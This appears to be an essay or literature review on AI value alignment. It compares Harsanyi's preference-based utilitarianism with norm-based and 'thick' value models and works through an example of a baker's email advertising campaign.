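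It is less clear that the utilities that explain how people gamble also measure how well off they are. Ng (1999) defends Harsanyi by arguing that they do. But there is evidence that people don't judge a society as they judge a lottery. *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006), a questionnaire experiment, found systematic differences between how respondents ranked risky payoffs and how they ranked distributions of income among people. This doesn't refute Harsanyi's account of how people ought to judge, but it means a learner can't simply infer people's ethical preferences from their choices about risk.

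An AI system that used this model would need to know how good each outcome is for each person, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Choices alone don't provide such a scale. The system would then rank every option, and the ranking wouldn't depend on how kind or hostile anyone is. The utilities must therefore cover only each person's own interest. If the manager counted a nurse's affection for a colleague along with her taste for night shifts, the colleague's interest would count twice.

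Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion without the imaginary lottery. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states the main principle that a prospect is better overall if it is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody else. If each person and the AI system also maximise expected utility, and all agree about the probabilities, the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities.

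A two-person example shows why other rules fail. Suppose two people can either get 4 each for certain or have a coin toss that gives 10 to one of them and 0 to the other. Both prefer the toss, since each expects 5 from it. But a planner who scores every outcome by its worst-off person gives both results of the toss a 0, and so chooses the certain 4 against their wishes.

The theorem does not determine the weights. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that some people's votes could count for more than others'. The council could give the newcomer's interests a weight of one in a million without violating any of the theorem's assumptions. To rule this out, we need the equal-chance argument or a separate principle that everybody counts equally.

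### Replacing preferences with norms or values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that a system's role should determine what it is aligned with. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a user wants, and that it helps her with hard choices by informing her, without pretending to know which option is best. It respects her values and doesn't manipulate them, and those values may take priority over her immediate request. It also respects other people. If a user is angry and wants to hurt somebody, the assistant might try to dissuade him and might refuse to do the harm itself.

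In this model, the protection of others doesn't depend on the user's λ, because it limits what the assistant will do for any user, kind or hostile. To find the right limits, developers need judgments from everyone the assistant affects, including its users, about how it ought to act. These judgments give developers criteria for good conduct rather than a ranking of outcomes, although they may still train a reward model to apply the criteria.

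Suppose most users say they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted stories. If a developer simply adds up their preferences, the copyright holders lose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the holders might have a veto, because respect for people requires taking their claims of ownership seriously. More generally, they want the people affected by each kind of system to negotiate its norms. Where negotiation is impractical, developers could use norms that people would have agreed to. If people can't agree at all, they can run separate systems, provided these place little burden on anyone else. For systems that place a large burden on others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope for agreement on at least minimal safety standards.

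*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes that developers represent values in more detail than a ranking or a written principle allows. A ranking can show that a woman puts her career before her friends, but not whether she does so out of ambition or because of family pressure. Written principles can be too vague to guide action. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant told to be helpful could supply them so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

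A "thick" model of value also records why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values. In one method, moral graph elicitation, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviews are meant to move people from slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice" to what they would pay attention to when making the choice, such as whether the girl has someone she trusts to talk to. The result is a set of values with reasons that connect them. If honesty conflicts with tact, for instance, respect for the listener may explain when each should come first.

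A thick model represents concern for others as a commitment with reasons, such as loyalty to a cooperative group, rather than as a weight on other people's payoffs. This could help a system distinguish duty from affection when both lead to the same choice. But the paper describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical". Zhi-Xuan and Gabriel are also among its more than 30 authors, so these critiques of preferences are not independent of one another.

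### Preferences against norms

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and a normative model can make it easier. Gabriel mentions the view that it is irrational to spend one's life counting blades of grass at the expense of health and relationships. A developer who built an assistant on that view might have it refuse to help someone who wants to spend her life that way. Defenders of preferences reply that she knows her own life better than the developer does and has to live with the result.

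Some normative models limit the danger of paternalism. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, a planner can't overrule something a person chooses under all conditions unless he first discards some of her choices as mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would leave hard choices to her. More importantly, paternalism is interference for a person's own sake, so it is a serious objection to correcting what people want for themselves but a weak one to rules about the interests of others. For example, an assistant that refuses to write a landlord's threatening letter is protecting the tenant, and the landlord's knowledge of his own life gives him no special authority over how much the tenant should count.

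Defenders of preferences can also point out that data can prove a claim about someone's preferences wrong. The hospital could have discovered the scheduling system's mistake about the nurse by letting her choose her own shifts after her colleague left. No such observation could show that everyone's interests should count equally.

But a successful prediction only shows that the learner has described someone correctly, and an accurate description of the hostile resident doesn't justify helping her. People can check a norm in a different way, by seeing what it leads to and arguing about whether they accept it. *Full-Stack Alignment* suggests that one value improves on another if it corrects an error or omission in the other. This check is slower and less conclusive than testing a prediction, since people may disagree about what counts as an error.

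Another argument for preferences is that a utility function can include almost any motive, a point many critics underestimate. It can have terms for altruism, envy, guilt and duty, as earlier sections showed, so concern for others is no reason to abandon utility functions. But a function with the right terms still doesn't determine which of them a system should act on. Someone has to decide, for example, whether the resident's envy deserves the same weight as her kindness.

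The best reply is to ask people which of their motives they want a system to act on. The resident might say she wants it to ignore her envy. That would solve the problem for motives she regrets, but not for motives she endorses even though they harm other people. It also assumes that what she says about her motives should count for more than what she does, and we can't establish that from her choices.

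Developers therefore can't avoid normative assumptions by sticking to preferences. Taking every choice at face value means counting mistakes, addictions and spite in the same way as considered wishes, which is itself a normative assumption. *Full-Stack Alignment* adds that developers could ask people to make endlessly many comparisons, so even deciding which to ask about requires some idea of what matters.

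An elaborate normative model isn't necessarily better than a simple one, because the people who wrote it may be wrong or biased. Many of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed rely on the aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless", which Anthropic popularised. One company's wording thus became a standard for researchers elsewhere, and most people who use the resulting systems had no say in it.

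Negotiation would give people a say, but it takes time and organisation. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, warns that participation places the burden of explaining values on communities, and that its quality may depend on the institutions they already have. Hypothetical agreement takes less time and organisation, but whoever works out what people would have agreed to has considerable power over the answer.

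Errors in norms can also go unnoticed. If most annotators don't recognise an insult against a minority, a system trained on their judgments of harm will repeat the insult while scoring well on those same judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to annotators from the groups most affected, who often know more about the harm. Revising norms later may not be enough if AI systems have influenced the people who revise them. Kanwal and Tran argue that such systems help shape what their users come to value. Users used to an assistant that always takes their side may come to think a good assistant does this. This danger is a reason to include people who don't use the system when norms are revised, but not a reason to go back to preferences, which AI systems can influence too.

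### One request under the three kinds of model

Suppose a baker asks an AI assistant to announce a sale to 10,000 local email addresses she bought. Each recipient would lose a few seconds, worth 3 cents, dealing with the message. She could instead email only the 2,000 people on the list who live nearby, or only 500 customers who signed up for news.

| Who gets the email | Her gain | Cost to recipients | Total |
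|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 addresses | $200 | $300 | −$100 |
| 2,000 people nearby | $180 | $60 | +$120 |
| 500 customers who signed up | $90 | $15 | +$75 |

An assistant that follows her revealed preferences would email all 10,000 people on the list, and including her concern for others would hardly change this. If her λ is 1, she gives their average interest as much weight as her own, but they lose only 3 cents each on average. Writing only to people nearby would cost her $20 and reduce this average loss by 2.4 cents, so she would prefer it only if her λ were above 833. Complete impartiality would be a λ of 10,000. Someone can therefore care about others a good deal by ordinary standards and still impose a cost on them when it is spread over many people.

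Correcting her preferences makes a difference only if she has made a mistake, such as believing that everyone on the list asked to receive offers. If she would drop the plan on learning the truth, an assistant that serves her informed preferences would drop it too. If she knows the facts and still wants to go ahead, it would send the emails. Under Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, the answer depends on how consistent her choices are. Suppose she picks all 10,000 when the screen describes them as "potential customers", but only the 500 when it describes the others as "people who did not sign up". The criterion then doesn't rank the two options, and the assistant would have to leave the decision to her.

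From Harsanyi's impartial standpoint, the assistant should write to the 2,000 people nearby, because this brings the highest total if a dollar matters equally to everyone. A system based on preferences could reach the same answer by counting the recipients' preferences along with hers, but her choices don't justify giving theirs equal weight.

Under a norm against unsolicited advertising, the baker can advertise only to the 500 customers. A good assistant in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sense could explain this to her and help her write to them. An assistant with a thick model of her values might first find out why she wants to advertise. If she mainly hopes that the neighbours will feel welcome in her shop, it could suggest putting a sign in the window inviting them to a tasting, which wasn't among her options.

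For the baker alone, following the norm lowers the total by $45 compared with writing to everyone nearby. But suppose all the local businesses wrote to everyone nearby, and each unwanted email came to cost its recipient 10 cents because people could no longer find the messages they needed. Writing to the 2,000 would then cost them $200 and earn her at most $180. Customers who signed up can cancel when they get too many messages, so writing to them might still cost only 3 cents each. An impartial person choosing one rule for all businesses would therefore choose the norm as well. In his 1977 essay, Harsanyi favoured judging rules this way instead of single acts. The two approaches would then disagree only if an assistant could make an exception for one baker without having to make it for everyone else who asked.
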